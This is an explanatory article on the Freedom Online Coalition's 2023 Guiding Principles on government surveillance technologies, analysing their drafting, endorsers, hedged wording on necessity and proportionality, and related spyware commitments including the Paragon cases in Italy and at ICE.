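# The Freedom Online Coalition's Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies

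## How the principles came about and who endorsed them, 2011 to March 2023

The Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies are a four-page voluntary text on how governments should use technology that monitors people or limits what they can reach online. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinates diplomacy on human rights online, published them on 30 March 2023. The United States chaired the coalition, which had 36 members at the time. The coalition timed the release for the second Summit for Democracy, part of a series of meetings that US President Joe Biden had begun in 2021. Eight other governments at the summit also endorsed the text.

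The Freedom Online Coalition's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) apply to three "areas of concern": internet controls (blocking, filtering or cutting off access to online services) that suppress rights; video surveillance that uses artificial intelligence to identify and follow people without an appropriate legal basis; and big data analytics that help a government enforce laws in a discriminatory way or target its critics. The principles do not cover a government's other surveillance unless that government chooses to apply them more widely.

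### The coalition and how it decides

The United States and thirteen other countries launched the coalition in the Netherlands on 8 December 2011, according to *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition*, a primer by DFRLab, a research unit of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council. During the Arab Spring that year, protesters organised on social media, and several governments responded by censoring content, spying on citizens or shutting platforms down. The primer is the fullest history of the coalition's first decade, but the coalition's secretariat told members that it contained inaccuracies, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Friends of the Chair Meeting #9* (2023), minutes of a December 2022 call that do not list the errors. The primer puts fourteen states at the launch but lists nineteen founders.

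The Coalition's founding idea is that people have the same rights online as offline. It applies states' existing obligations, such as those on free expression and privacy, to the internet without creating any new right. For example, a state that is barred from arbitrarily opening people's letters is also barred from arbitrarily reading their email. The UN Human Rights Council took up the same idea in a July 2012 resolution.

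The coalition has no legal personality, and its members' financial contributions are voluntary. A different country takes the chair each year and draws up a Program of Action, the work plan for its term. A smaller group of governments, called the Friends of the Chair until 2023 and the Steering Committee since then, advises the chair. The secretariat, the Support Unit, is part of Global Partners Digital, a London non-profit, and DFRLab put its 2022 budget at just over $625,000.

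Coalition members decide by consensus, usually through a "silence procedure". The Support Unit sends a text to every government with a deadline for objections. A government that objects "breaks silence"; if none does, the text passes. This lets three dozen foreign ministries agree on a text in a few weeks, but a government's silence is weak evidence of conviction, since a ministry that barely read the draft counts the same as one that went through it line by line. The rules also provide for a secret ballot, in which at least half the members must vote and two thirds of those voting must approve. As of March 2023 the coalition had never held one. According to DFRLab in late 2022, it had also never used its procedure for expelling a member.

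Outsiders can formally advise the coalition through its Advisory Network, which it created in 2017. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Advisory Network* page describes an independent group of people from civil society, universities and companies. Its members have included staff of Access Now, Article 19, Microsoft and Amazon. The network can volunteer advice on a subject it thinks the governments should address, or comment on a draft when they ask, but the governments decide what to do with the advice.

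### What the coalition had already said about surveillance

Surveillance was an awkward subject for the coalition well before 2023. In June 2013, former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden began disclosing the scale of surveillance by the United States, a founding member, and its partners. DFRLab says that one of the coalition's working groups seriously discussed state surveillance afterward, but that some civil society participants lost faith in the coalition when governments did little with the group's recommendations.

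In October 2014 the coalition issued a joint statement on the use and export of surveillance technology. According to the coalition's summary on its page *FOC Documents*, the members were increasingly concerned about arbitrary or even unlawful surveillance "in many countries", in breach of human rights law. They welcomed steps to update the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and goods with both civil and military uses, but thought governments and companies had to do more. They also reaffirmed that they would respect human rights in their own practice.

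The statement on artificial intelligence and human rights followed in November 2020. A task force of governments, civil society, academics and companies, led by Canada, wrote it. It was more specific about technology. The members expressed concern over "documented and ongoing" repressive uses of AI and named facial recognition and automated content moderation as examples. They called on governments to refrain from such uses and to keep public-sector AI within human rights law. With this statement and earlier ones on network disruptions in 2017 and internet censorship in 2018, the coalition had already taken positions on much of what became the first two areas of concern.

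The 2023 text therefore added little new condemnation. The new part was its attempt to describe acceptable practice, down to procurement, testing, record-keeping and the training of officials.

### The American chairship and the drafting

The United States had belonged to the coalition from the start but had never chaired it. At the first Summit for Democracy, in December 2021, the Biden administration promised to strengthen the group, and in June 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the United States would take the chair for 2023. The US State Department said in *The United States Assumes the 2023 Chairship of the Freedom Online Coalition* (2023) that the aim was to work with members on the standards and norms that govern new technologies. The administration also wanted results to show at its second summit in March 2023, and the chairship gave it a standing group of governments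 with which to draft them.

The American Program of Action had four policy areas: fundamental freedoms, digital authoritarianism and the misuse of technology, safeguards for AI, and digital inclusion. It addressed surveillance technologies under misuse, with a general commitment to counter abuse. When the Friends of the Chair discussed the draft program in December 2022, Denmark asked for a balance between looking inwards and looking outwards on misuse. This was a fair request, since the group's members also run surveillance systems.

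The principles were drafted quickly. A third draft was in circulation by 25 January 2023, with comments due by the end of the month, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Friends of the Chair Meeting #1* (2023). Its working title ended with the additional words "and Subsequent Data Generation, Management, and Use". Slovakia became the coalition's 36th member in the week of 25 January.

On 28 February the United States told the Friends of the Chair that it would send out the final draft that day, that members had until early March to mark up changes, and that they could not negotiate at the summit. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Friends of the Chair Meeting #2* (2023) also shows how the chair presented the document to other governments: voluntary, non-binding, limited to the three areas of concern, and directed at the misuse of technology rather than the technology itself. Germany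 and Finland asked whether this was a coalition text or one for heads of government. The United States replied that it would carry the coalition's name and count as a product of the summit, and that other participants could endorse it. It also said each country could decide whether its leader needed to approve the text, so an endorsement does not prove that a president or prime minister saw it.

By 22 March the principles had passed the silence procedure, under which members consent by not objecting, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Friends of the Chair Meeting #3* (2023). At that meeting the United Kingdom pointed out that Tunisia, one of the consenting members, appeared in Access Now's latest report on internet shutdowns.

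The Advisory Network discussed its input on 18 January, thirteen days before the deadline for comments on the third draft, so the governments consulted it while the text was still open. The minutes from January to March do not record what it advised or whether the drafters changed anything in response. The Freedom Online Coalition's End of Year Report 2023 credits the United States with leading the work and says that the coalition's outputs in general "welcomed input" from the network and others. The report mentions a public consultation on a set of principles for aid donors that the coalition published that October, but its entry on the surveillance principles mentions none.

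### Washington, 27 to 30 March 2023

The coalition met in Washington on Monday 27 and Tuesday 28 March, just ahead of the summit. According to its meeting summary (Freedom Online Coalition, 2023), 25 member governments and 25 Advisory Network members took part, in person or online. On Monday morning the governments met at the White House to discuss the coalition's rules and funding, and heard from officials about the executive order on commercial spyware that Biden signed that day. The Advisory Network met separately to discuss how the coalition might hold its own members to account over censorship, surveillance and shutdowns.

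That afternoon Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, publicly previewed the principles at the Atlantic Council. The transcript, DFRLab's *Wendy Sherman on the United States' priorities*, records her announcing that coalition members "and other partners" would set out the principles later that week. She described them as responsible practices that reflect the rule of law, address unequal effects on certain communities and minimize data collection. Most of her examples of abuse came from Cuba, Venezuela, Iran, Russia and China, but she conceded that no democracy was perfect and that guidelines adopted today "might seem outdated as soon as tomorrow".

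The United States considered launching the principles on Monday 27 March but held them for the Summit for Democracy, which Biden opened on Wednesday 29 March. That afternoon, officials told reporters that over 40 participating states had already endorsed the principles, which would come out the next day (White House, *Background Press Call Previewing Day Two of the Summit for Democracy*, 2023). On Thursday 30 March, the coalition released the text, and Blinken led a session on technology and democracy at the Washington Convention Center (VOA, *Blinken Urges Democracies to Use Technology to Help Citizens*, 2023).

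### The 44 endorsing states

In a fact sheet for the summit, the White House listed every government behind the principles.

| Group | Governments |
|---|---|
| Coalition members in Europe and the Caucasus (22) | Austria, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
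| Coalition members in the Americas (6) | Argentina, Canada, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, United States |
| Coalition members in Asia and the Pacific (5) | Australia, Japan, Maldives, Mongolia, New Zealand |
| Coalition members in Africa (3) | Ghana, Kenya, Tunisia |
| Other summit participants (8) | Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Ecuador, Iceland, Kosovo, Malta, North Macedonia |

That makes 44, including the United States. The US State Department announced that the United States was proud to "join 44" participating states, which would literally make 45, but its note names only the same 36 members, including the United States, and the same eight others. Loose drafting is the more likely explanation, though a copying error is conceivable because the wording comes from a repost on the news site hstoday, not from the department's own archive. Nextgov's *Guiding Principles on Spyware Emphasize Human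 Rights, Accountability* (2023) also gave the total as 44.

The coalition's End of Year Report lists eleven endorsers from outside the coalition, including four that were not on the March list (Colombia, Greece, Slovenia and Ukraine). Iceland is no longer listed among them, presumably because it had since become a member. With the four additions, 48 governments had endorsed the principles by the end of 2023.

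### What an endorsement commits a state to

Endorsing the principles creates no new legal obligations. The governments call the text "voluntary and non-legally binding" in its opening line, and they allow implementation to vary with each country's legal system. The text sets no deadline, requires no reporting and gives no one the power to hear complaints. Existing obligations still apply. A party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, must refrain from arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy whether or not it endorsed the principles.

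A state that endorses the principles makes a public commitment, which journalists, opposition parties and other governments can later quote back at it. This puts some pressure on governments that mind being embarrassed. The coalition itself could add little to that pressure, and its members knew it. In March 2023, the United States responded to the Advisory Network's concerns about accountability by proposing that members be required to report on themselves in the Universal Periodic Review, the UN's regular examination of each country's human rights record. The Netherlands supported self-reporting but said it had understood the existing reference to the review as guidance for dealing with countries outside the coalition.

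States that joined later did not automatically take on the principles. New members commit to the coalition's "underpinning documents", such as the founding declaration and the terms of reference, but the coalition files the principles separately, under joint statements. Iceland, which joined later, had already endorsed the principles at the summit. South Korea co-hosted the summit and endorsed a parallel code of conduct on export controls there, but it appears on neither list of outside endorsers of the principles. By September 2023 it was the coalition's 38th member, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Steering Committee Monthly Meeting 7 September 2023* (2024). The following month, the US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council delivered the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023) on behalf of 59 countries, including all coalition members.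 That statement built on the principles, so South Korea has backed their general approach but, as far as the published lists show, has not endorsed the text.

The Freedom Online Coalition reported 41 member governments in 2024. The United States withdrew in February 2026, which would leave 40 in late 2026 if no other government has joined or left since the 2024 count.

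## What the text of March 2023 says and where it leaves room

The governments of the Freedom Online Coalition defined surveillance technologies very broadly, then applied their principles to a small part of what they had defined. Their definition can include any product or service that can be used to detect, intercept, collect, process, analyse or retain sensitive data, identifying information or communications. Wiretaps, face-matching cameras, ordinary police databases and spyware all meet it, although the word "spyware" does not appear in the text. The governments described surveillance technologies as potentially important tools for protecting national security and public safety and for investigating crime. They objected only to misuse, and the scope clause lists the kinds they meant.

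### The scope clause

The wording narrows each of the three areas of concern. Internet controls count only if a government uses them to suppress human rights and "unjustly limit access to information". A court order blocking a site that sells stolen card numbers would presumably not qualify. Video surveillance counts if a government adds AI tools to "persistently identify and monitor people without an appropriate legal basis". Big data analytics count if they support discriminatory law enforcement and target critics or vulnerable groups "as a means to enforce social and political control".

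The Guiding Principles do not explain what makes a restriction unjust or a legal basis appropriate, or assign an outside body to decide. Each government therefore judges its own conduct, and a government that uses data analytics for political control is unlikely to admit it.

A tap on a single suspect's phone is outside all three areas, so the principles do not cover it unless a state chooses to extend them. Most of the bulk interception that Snowden disclosed is probably outside too, since collecting internet traffic neither restricts access to information nor involves cameras. The principles would cover it only if an agency then ran analytics on the traffic for the purposes the clause describes.

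Alongside the scope clause, the governments listed several things they should not do with these technologies, such as unjustifiably interfere with free expression or use them for gender-based violence or discrimination. They also should not limit people's bodily autonomy, including by unlawfully collecting or misusing data on reproductive and sexual health or by distributing intimate images.

### The nine principles

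All nine Guiding Principles use "should". The text never uses "must" or "shall", which is normal for a non-binding document, and in several places it uses wording weaker than "should".

| Principle | What governments should do | Where the wording is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate legal protections | Follow domestic law and international obligations; prevent and address violations; offer effective remedies | Use "may incorporate" necessity and proportionality |
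| Nondiscrimination | Avoid targeting people solely for traits such as race, religion or political opinion; evaluate systems for bias | "Strive to" reduce unequal effects on different groups |
| Oversight and accountability | Allow access to judicial or administrative review; adopt oversight mechanisms | "Are encouraged to" log uses and seek outside views |
| Transparency | Be open about the general legal framework, the safeguards and procurement policies | "Consider" how to notify people under surveillance |
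| Limitations on data scope and collection | Limit what they collect, and how long they keep it, to what a legitimate objective calls for | "Relevant" data will do as well as "necessary" data |
| Secure post-acquisition data handling | Use and share data consistently with the purpose of collecting it; hold contractors to safeguards | Safeguards need only be "appropriate" |
| Respect for human rights, including privacy | "Work to ensure" that technologies have built-in protections | Limit and delete data "where appropriate" |
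| Integrity | Use secure equipment; test that it is effective, safe and lawful | "Strive for" realistic test conditions |
| Training | Keep officials well informed and give them ongoing legal advice | "Aim for" recurring training; "could consider" learning from peers |

Some of the weaker provisions undermine the firmer ones. Governments should have oversight mechanisms, but the Guiding Principles only encourage them to log how they use the technology. Without a log, an inspector cannot easily find out who searched a database or why. Anyone who claims redress should have access to an effective remedy, but governments need only consider how to give people notice, and a person who never learns of the surveillance will not know to seek one.

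The Guiding Principles are firmer about contractors. Companies that handle surveillance data for a government should be subject to rules on disclosing breaches and reporting misuse, face penalties for misusing data, and follow reasonable deletion schedules. Whistleblowers should have protection. The Principles also cover harmless details that can become sensitive when combined, such as a phone's location matched to the address of a clinic. Governments should share such data only in line with applicable laws and policies.

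### Necessity and proportionality

The main weak point is in the first principle. Under it, governments' use of surveillance technologies should comply with domestic law and international obligations, and "may incorporate principles such as lawfulness, necessity, proportionality, or reasonableness". Necessity and proportionality are human rights tests. A measure is necessary if a government needs it for a legitimate aim, and proportionate if that aim justifies its harm to rights. The word "may" makes both tests optional, and "or reasonableness" lets governments use a different standard instead. Lawfulness is also listed as optional, but this matters less because the sentence already calls for compliance with the law.

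The word "necessary" appears again in the principle on data collection, under which governments should keep to what is "relevant or necessary and appropriate". Relevance is much easier to show than necessity. A month of footage from every camera in a neighbourhood might be relevant to a burglary inquiry, but very little of it would be necessary.

Campaigners had asked the coalition for much more a decade earlier. Privacy groups and experts drew up thirteen principles, set out in Necessary and Proportionate's *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013). Access Now and Article 19, which have both had staff on the coalition's Advisory Network, helped write them, according to Necessary and Proportionate's *About the Principles*.

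Under the thirteen principles, states must limit communications surveillance to what is "strictly and demonstrably necessary". It must be the only means of achieving a legitimate aim, or the means least likely to infringe human rights, and the state has to prove this. To show proportionality in a criminal investigation, the state must convince an independent judge of five things:

- It is highly probable that someone has committed or will commit a serious crime.
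- The information sought would provide evidence of that crime.
- Investigators have exhausted less invasive techniques.
- They will access only what is reasonably relevant, and promptly destroy or return any excess.
- Only the specified authority will access the information, and only for the authorised purpose.

The state must also notify the people concerned early enough for them to appeal, unless this would seriously jeopardise the purpose of the surveillance or endanger someone's life. These rules apply only to surveillance of communications, so they would not cover most street cameras. They apply whatever the purpose of that surveillance, including national security.

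At the coalition's conference in Tunis in June 2013, civil society groups urged members to "adopt, comply with, and implement" the thirteen principles, according to Access Now's *Civil society calls for human rights to underpin surveillance* (2013). Before the next conference, in Tallinn, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, and 60 other organisations asked members' foreign ministers for details of alleged spying on civil society (EFF, 2014). The Tallinn declaration recognised "growing global concern" about surveillance, but the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of campaigners, called the lack of strong condemnation "disappointing and unacceptable".

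In the *FOC Joint Statement on the Use and Export of Surveillance Technology* (October 2014), members of the Freedom Online Coalition committed themselves to the rule of law, legitimate purpose, non-arbitrariness, effective oversight and transparency, but did not mention necessity or proportionality. The 2023 text was a small advance because the governments at least named those two tests.

The looser wording can reasonably be defended. Any one of 36 governments could have blocked the text, and their legal traditions differ. European courts and data protection authorities judge government access to data by necessity and proportionality, while judges in English-speaking countries often ask whether a measure is reasonable. The lawyer Kenneth Propp noted in *Gentlemen's Rules for Reading Each Other's Mail* (2023) that the United States has long argued that the two approaches are functionally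 equivalent. If so, the text lists different names for much the same test.

In *Comments by the State* (2021), a reply to a UN expert's report on privacy in the United States, the US government rejected his assumption that necessity and proportionality reflect current international law. It argued that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy but requires neither test. Two years later, an American chair was unlikely to propose a text that required both.

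Governments disagree about what binding human rights law requires, as the American position shows, and this also weakens the defence that such law applies regardless of the wording. European governments answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which reviews their surveillance laws whether or not they endorsed the principles. The optional wording therefore matters most in countries whose laws and courts impose few requirements on the police and intelligence services.

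Countries with different legal traditions had already agreed to firmer wording. In the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022), adopted three months before the principles, 38 countries stated that their access to such data is not excessive and accords with "legal standards of necessity, proportionality, reasonableness" and others. Twenty-eight of the coalition's 36 members were among them, including the United States. The declaration has its own loopholes, because it too mentions reasonableness and each country interprets the standards within its own legal framework. But its signatories said they already meet these standards.

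The Guiding Principles cite this declaration, and their clause on balancing the public's interest in information against official secrecy is almost identical to the OECD's. So the coalition presumably chose "may incorporate" deliberately, perhaps to accommodate the eight members outside the OECD, or because the principles cover much more than data held by companies.

The Freedom Online Coalition and its partners repeated the optional wording almost exactly in their October 2023 statement to the UN Human Rights Council. UN member states used firmer language in the General Assembly's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024), which is also non-binding. They recalled that states "should ensure" that any interference with privacy is consistent with legality, necessity and proportionality.

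### AI and biometric tools

The Guiding Principles address AI in several places. Developers of automated surveillance systems should use transparent and "understandable" design practices. Work to prevent bias should begin at the design stage, and governments should routinely evaluate systems in use for discriminatory effects. Governments should also provide human oversight, but the text does not specify whether a person should approve each decision or only supervise the system as a whole.

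The Guiding Principles say that testing should take account of both the technology and its operators, in conditions as close as possible to actual use. Face-matching software that performs well on passport photos, for example, may do badly on people walking past a camera in the rain. The Principles also say that realistic testing might not always be possible.

The Guiding Principles give six examples of biometric tools: fingerprint scans, DNA analytics, and facial, speech, gait and iris recognition. Governments should use these "only when lawful and appropriate in the circumstances", balancing the interests at stake. This resembles a proportionality test, but the Guiding Principles do not indicate how much weight privacy should have. They do not rule out any biometric tool, even for scanning whole crowds.

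The *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020) went further than the 2023 principles in one respect. It called for processes such as impact assessments to consider risks to human rights before a system goes into use and throughout its life, and for people likely to suffer disproportionate harm to have a chance to contribute. The 2023 principles go into more detail on testing and training but do not mention impact assessments.

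In 2024, the UN General Assembly went further than either text. It stressed that facial recognition and other remote biometric surveillance raise serious concerns about proportionality without proper safeguards. It also encouraged states to stop using AI applications that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law.

### An example: facial recognition on street cameras

Suppose a city police force adds live facial recognition to its street cameras. The software compares every passing face with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts an officer to likely matches.

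Whether the scope clause covers this system depends on what the software keeps. The force is clearly combining video surveillance with AI, but the clause applies only if the system also "persistently" identifies and monitors people. Software that recorded each person's movements from camera to camera would do so. If the software instead deletes every unmatched face within a second, the force could argue that it identifies hardly anyone, even though the cameras run all day.

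If the national parliament has passed a law authorising live facial recognition, a police force can argue that it has an appropriate legal basis, and therefore that its system is not an area of concern and none of the nine principles apply. The argument is harder to make if the force relies on general policing powers, though the Guiding Principles do not rule these out as a legal basis.

Taken literally, the clause would apply the advice on testing, bias and training only to video systems without an appropriate legal basis, which no government should be running. The nine principles make more sense as precautions that keep a lawful system from becoming abusive, and the governments did describe them as a guide to "responsible use" that would prevent misuse. But because the text limits the principles to three areas, a reluctant police force could still cite it as a reason to ignore them.

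If the force follows the principles, it should be open about the legal basis and safeguards, and a person whom officers stop after a false match should have access to a remedy. It should test the software on its own streets, including at night and in crowds, and observe how officers respond to alerts. The officers should know the system's limits. The force should set a time limit for keeping footage and hold its software supplier to the safeguards for contractors. It need only consider putting up signs to warn passers-by, and the principles only encourage it to log its searches.

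The force should also check for bias, and an average error rate is not enough for that. The UN General Assembly has noted reports that facial recognition is less accurate for certain groups. Suppose that 50,000 people pass the cameras in a day, 40,000 from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority. The software reports a false match for one in every 2,000 majority faces and one in every 500 minority faces, so each group has 20 false matches a day. The overall error rate is below one in 1,000, but the minority, a fifth of the people scanned, accounts for half of the false matches. The force should discover this through routine evaluation and "strive to mitigate" it. The nondiscrimination principle does not require the force to switch the system off in the meantime.

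The force could do all of this without asking whether it needs facial recognition. To pass a necessity test, it would have to show that it could not find the wanted people by less intrusive means, such as sending officers to their last known addresses. To pass a proportionality test, it would have to justify scanning 50,000 faces a day to find a handful of suspects. That might be possible if the watchlist contained only murder suspects, but it would be much harder if the list included people with unpaid fines. A government that endorsed the principles can require its police to pass both tests, or it can require only that their use of the technology be reasonable.

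## Spyware: absent from the text, added by later commitments, 2023 to 2026

Commercial spyware is software sold by companies that gives a government covert access to a person's phone or computer. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) contains a detailed definition. A product counts as commercial spyware if the customer can use it from a distance, without the consent of the device's owner or user, to do any of these things:

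- read or copy what is on the device or passes through it
- record calls, or switch on the microphone or camera
- track the device's location

Spyware is more intrusive than a wiretap, which captures calls only from the day it starts. Spyware can also retrieve years of old messages and photographs, and can record conversations near the phone when nobody is using it.

The Guiding Principles never mention spyware, and it does not clearly fall within any of their three areas of concern. Spyware does not block websites. An officer who uses it to turn on a suspect's phone camera is conducting video surveillance, but not the AI-driven kind in the scope clause. Big data analytics is the closest fit. If an intelligence service used software to map a protest movement from messages on hundreds of hacked phones, the principles would probably apply to the analysis, but not necessarily to the hacking.

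Some of the press nevertheless presented the text as a set of spyware rules. Nextgov called it "Guiding Principles on Spyware" in a headline. The confusion is understandable, since Biden signed an order on spyware three days before the coalition released the principles. According to DFRLab's transcript, Sherman also presented both at the Atlantic Council as steps towards a single goal of the American chairship.

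### The US executive order of 27 March 2023

Biden's order bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware operationally if they determine, from credible information, that it poses a significant security or counterintelligence risk to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. A product could pose the first risk if, for example, a foreign government has used it to break into American officials' devices. Evidence of the second could be that a foreign government has used the vendor's spyware to intimidate journalists or dissidents, or that the vendor supplies governments that, according to State Department reports, engage in systematic repression.

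A bad record does not automatically disqualify a vendor. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor knew or should have known about the risk, and whether it has taken steps to remove that risk, such as cancelling contracts.

An agency that wants to use a product must first review a classified intelligence assessment of the spyware market. One of six senior officials, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security or the director of the CIA, must certify that the product does not pose either risk. The agency then notifies the president's national security adviser and waits up to seven days before using the product. It must also report to the adviser every year. Asking a third party to use the product on the agency's behalf counts as using it.

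Agencies may still buy spyware for testing and research, and in "extraordinary circumstances" one of the six officials can waive a ban for up to a year. According to *Spy Games* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the order does not address spyware that the government makes itself, or use by state and local authorities. The order's test for risk of improper use also covers only use by foreigners. An agency does not have to show under the order that its own hacking is necessary or proportionate, so Americans depend on the Constitution and other laws for that protection.

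The order still appears to be in force in late 2026. The US immigration agency cited it as a current requirement in April 2026, and in July a senator asked the agency for the reports due under it. But a president can revoke an executive order without consulting Congress.

### The other commitments of 2023

On 30 March 2023, the day the principles came out, a group of governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on export controls, which covers the sale of technology rather than its use. Subscribers agree to try to keep their laws up to date so that they can control exports to buyers who might use the technology for serious human rights abuses. They also share information about threats and encourage companies to check their customers.

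The law firm Thompson Hine lists 24 subscribing states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. All except South Korea also endorsed the principles. The list does not include Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies started, or Italy.

Eleven governments issued a joint statement on spyware the same day: Australia, Britain, Canada, Costa Rica, Denmark, France, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. In the Biden administration's *Efforts To Counter the Proliferation and Misuse of Commercial Spyware* (2023), they acknowledged that democracies had misused spyware too. They promised "robust guardrails" on their own use and said they would prevent exports to buyers likely to use the technology for malicious hacking. More governments joined in 2024, including Germany, Japan and Poland.

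This statement connects the principles to spyware. The signatories commit to implementing both the principles and the export code, "where applicable and subject to national legal frameworks". One reason for "where applicable" may be that Costa Rica, Sweden and Switzerland were not among the code's 24 subscribers. All eleven signatories had endorsed the principles, but a government could still use the phrase to argue that they do not apply to spyware, because spyware is not one of the principles' areas of concern. That argument would look evasive, since the whole statement is about spyware, but the signatories did not add a sentence to rule it out.

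The UN Human Rights Council statement of 4 October 2023 partly closed the gap. In it, governments listed "intrusive surveillance software, including commercial spyware" alongside the three original areas of concern and said that states should not use any of these tools arbitrarily or unlawfully to infringe privacy or curb dissent. But they kept the optional "may incorporate" wording on necessity and proportionality.

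The coalition's website has two versions of this statement, which differ only in whether they include Cameroon. *Heightened Risks Associated with Surveillance Technologies* (Freedom Online Coalition, 2023) lists 59 countries, including Cameroon, while the other version (Freedom Online Coalition, 2023) lists 58. Each version's stated total matches its list. The first is probably right because it is labelled "as delivered", although Cameroon might have signed late. Both lists include Israel and every state that endorsed the principles in March except Kosovo, which is not a UN member.

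### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss commercial hacking tools, including spyware. At a second conference, in Paris in April 2025, governments agreed a code of practice for states, and more than twenty have backed it. Its four themes are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency.

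The code mainly concerns hacking tools, which the principles left out. It covers how governments buy and use these tools and how they control their export. But like the principles, it is voluntary, and its supporters accept that governments may use such tools lawfully.

| Commitment | Date | Governments | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 27 March 2023 | United States | Yes, on federal agencies |
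| Export control code of conduct | 30 March 2023 | 24 | No |
| Joint statement on spyware | 30 March 2023 | 11 at first | No |
| UN Human Rights Council statement | 4 October 2023 | Probably 59 | No |
| Pall Mall code of practice | April 2025 | More than 20 | No |

The only binding commitment is one the United States imposed on itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware or other intrusion tools (Michigan Public, *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*, 2026). In *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (2026), Amirfar called on states to work toward a binding and enforceable framework.

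### Would the principles restrain a regular customer?

Three days before the principles came out, Juan Carlos Lara, who ran the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales and sat on the coalition's Advisory Network, spoke on a panel after Sherman's speech. He said he could easily think of a couple of Latin American countries that regularly bought spyware, and that one of them belonged to the coalition. He called this "very problematic" and doubted whether the principles would produce "any kinds of restraint" in how such governments bought and used spyware. He did not name the country. The coalition's Latin American members at the time were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Mexico.

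The panel was more positive about the executive order, which Biden had signed that day. Lara called it "a very good first step" and hoped other countries would follow, with bans that went beyond commercial products. Alissa Starzak of the internet company Cloudflare also saw it as a first step, and noted that a government restricting itself is different from it restricting others.

Adeboye Adegoke of Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, said that when his organisation challenged surveillance in Nigeria years earlier, a minister replied that even the US government was doing it. The US order gave campaigners an answer, but it works only as long as the US government is seen to restrain itself. The order's first serious test involved the same company as a spying scandal in Italy.

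### Italy and Paragon

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, sells spyware called Graphite to governments. Graphite reportedly gives access to the messaging apps on a phone rather than control of the whole device, according to Citizen Lab's *Paragon's Spyware* (2025). US Senator Gary Peters has said it can also activate microphones and cameras. Under either description, Graphite meets the American definition of commercial spyware, because the ability to read messages is enough.

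Paragon, which has marketed itself as more ethical than its competitors, makes the spyware Graphite. In January 2025, WhatsApp revealed that Graphite had been used against about 90 WhatsApp users in various countries. The targets included journalists and activists, and several were Italian.

The Italian government denied that its intelligence services had spied on journalists. In June 2025, parliament's intelligence oversight committee, Copasir, reported that the services had used Graphite, with legal authorisation, on activists who help migrants at sea. It found no evidence that they had used it on Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage and one of those WhatsApp had warned.

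Sandvik (2026) recounts in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* that Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, confirmed that two journalists and two activists in the Italian case had been targeted. Italian prosecutors have also confirmed that Graphite was used against journalists and activists, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). Forensic traces on a phone can identify the spyware but not necessarily the customer. The evidence that Italy spied on the activists is strong because Copasir confirmed it, but it is still unclear who spied on the journalists.

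Paragon told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that it had offered to help determine whether Graphite had been used against a journalist, and that it ended its contract after the Italian authorities declined. But Paragon seems to have limited ability to police its customers. Sandvik, citing *Wired*, writes that the company has no technical way to know whether they misuse the software.

Italy had endorsed the principles and supported the UN statement, but it was not among the original signatories of the joint statement on spyware. Based on Copasir's account, Italy could argue that it complied even if the principles applied, because the surveillance of the activists was authorised by law and the tests of necessity and proportionality are optional. The journalists' case is harder because the principles call for access to an effective remedy, which is difficult to seek without knowing who was responsible.

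Parliament investigated and published some of its findings. But Copasir's powers come from Italian law, so the inquiry is not evidence that the principles worked.

The scandal does not seem to have hurt Paragon's business. The American investment firm AE Industrial Partners bought the company in late 2024 and merged it with REDLattice, a US cybersecurity firm. Smalley (2026) reported in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that the two earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29% on the previous year, and plan to list on the Nasdaq.

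Italy was probably not the only endorsing state with access to Graphite. Citizen Lab mapped servers and identified suspected Paragon deployments in Australia, Canada and Denmark, among other countries, according to Schneier on Security's *Report on Paragon Spyware*. All three countries signed the joint statement on spyware. Signing does not prevent them from buying spyware, and the presence of a server does not show that anyone misused it.

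### The US immigration agency and Paragon

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024. Within weeks, the Biden administration stopped work on it to check whether it complied with the executive order. That stoppage is the best evidence that the order restrained anyone, but the Trump administration reactivated the contract in August 2025. None of the voluntary commitments is known to have stopped a purchase.

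By then WhatsApp had exposed the misuse of Graphite. Under the order, a foreign government's use of spyware to intimidate journalists or activists is a warning sign, but agencies can give a vendor credit for cancelling contracts, as Paragon had done in Italy. An official could therefore have approved Graphite without openly defying the order.

In a letter to members of Congress on 1 April 2026, ICE (2026) acknowledged approving a tool for use against foreign terrorist organisations that communicate through encrypted platforms, particularly those trafficking fentanyl. Todd Lyons, the agency's acting director, wrote that he had certified the tool under the order. However, the order allows only six officials to do this. The head of ICE is not one of them, and the Secretary of Homeland Security cannot delegate the task. The secretary might have certified the tool separately, but Lyons did not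 mention it.

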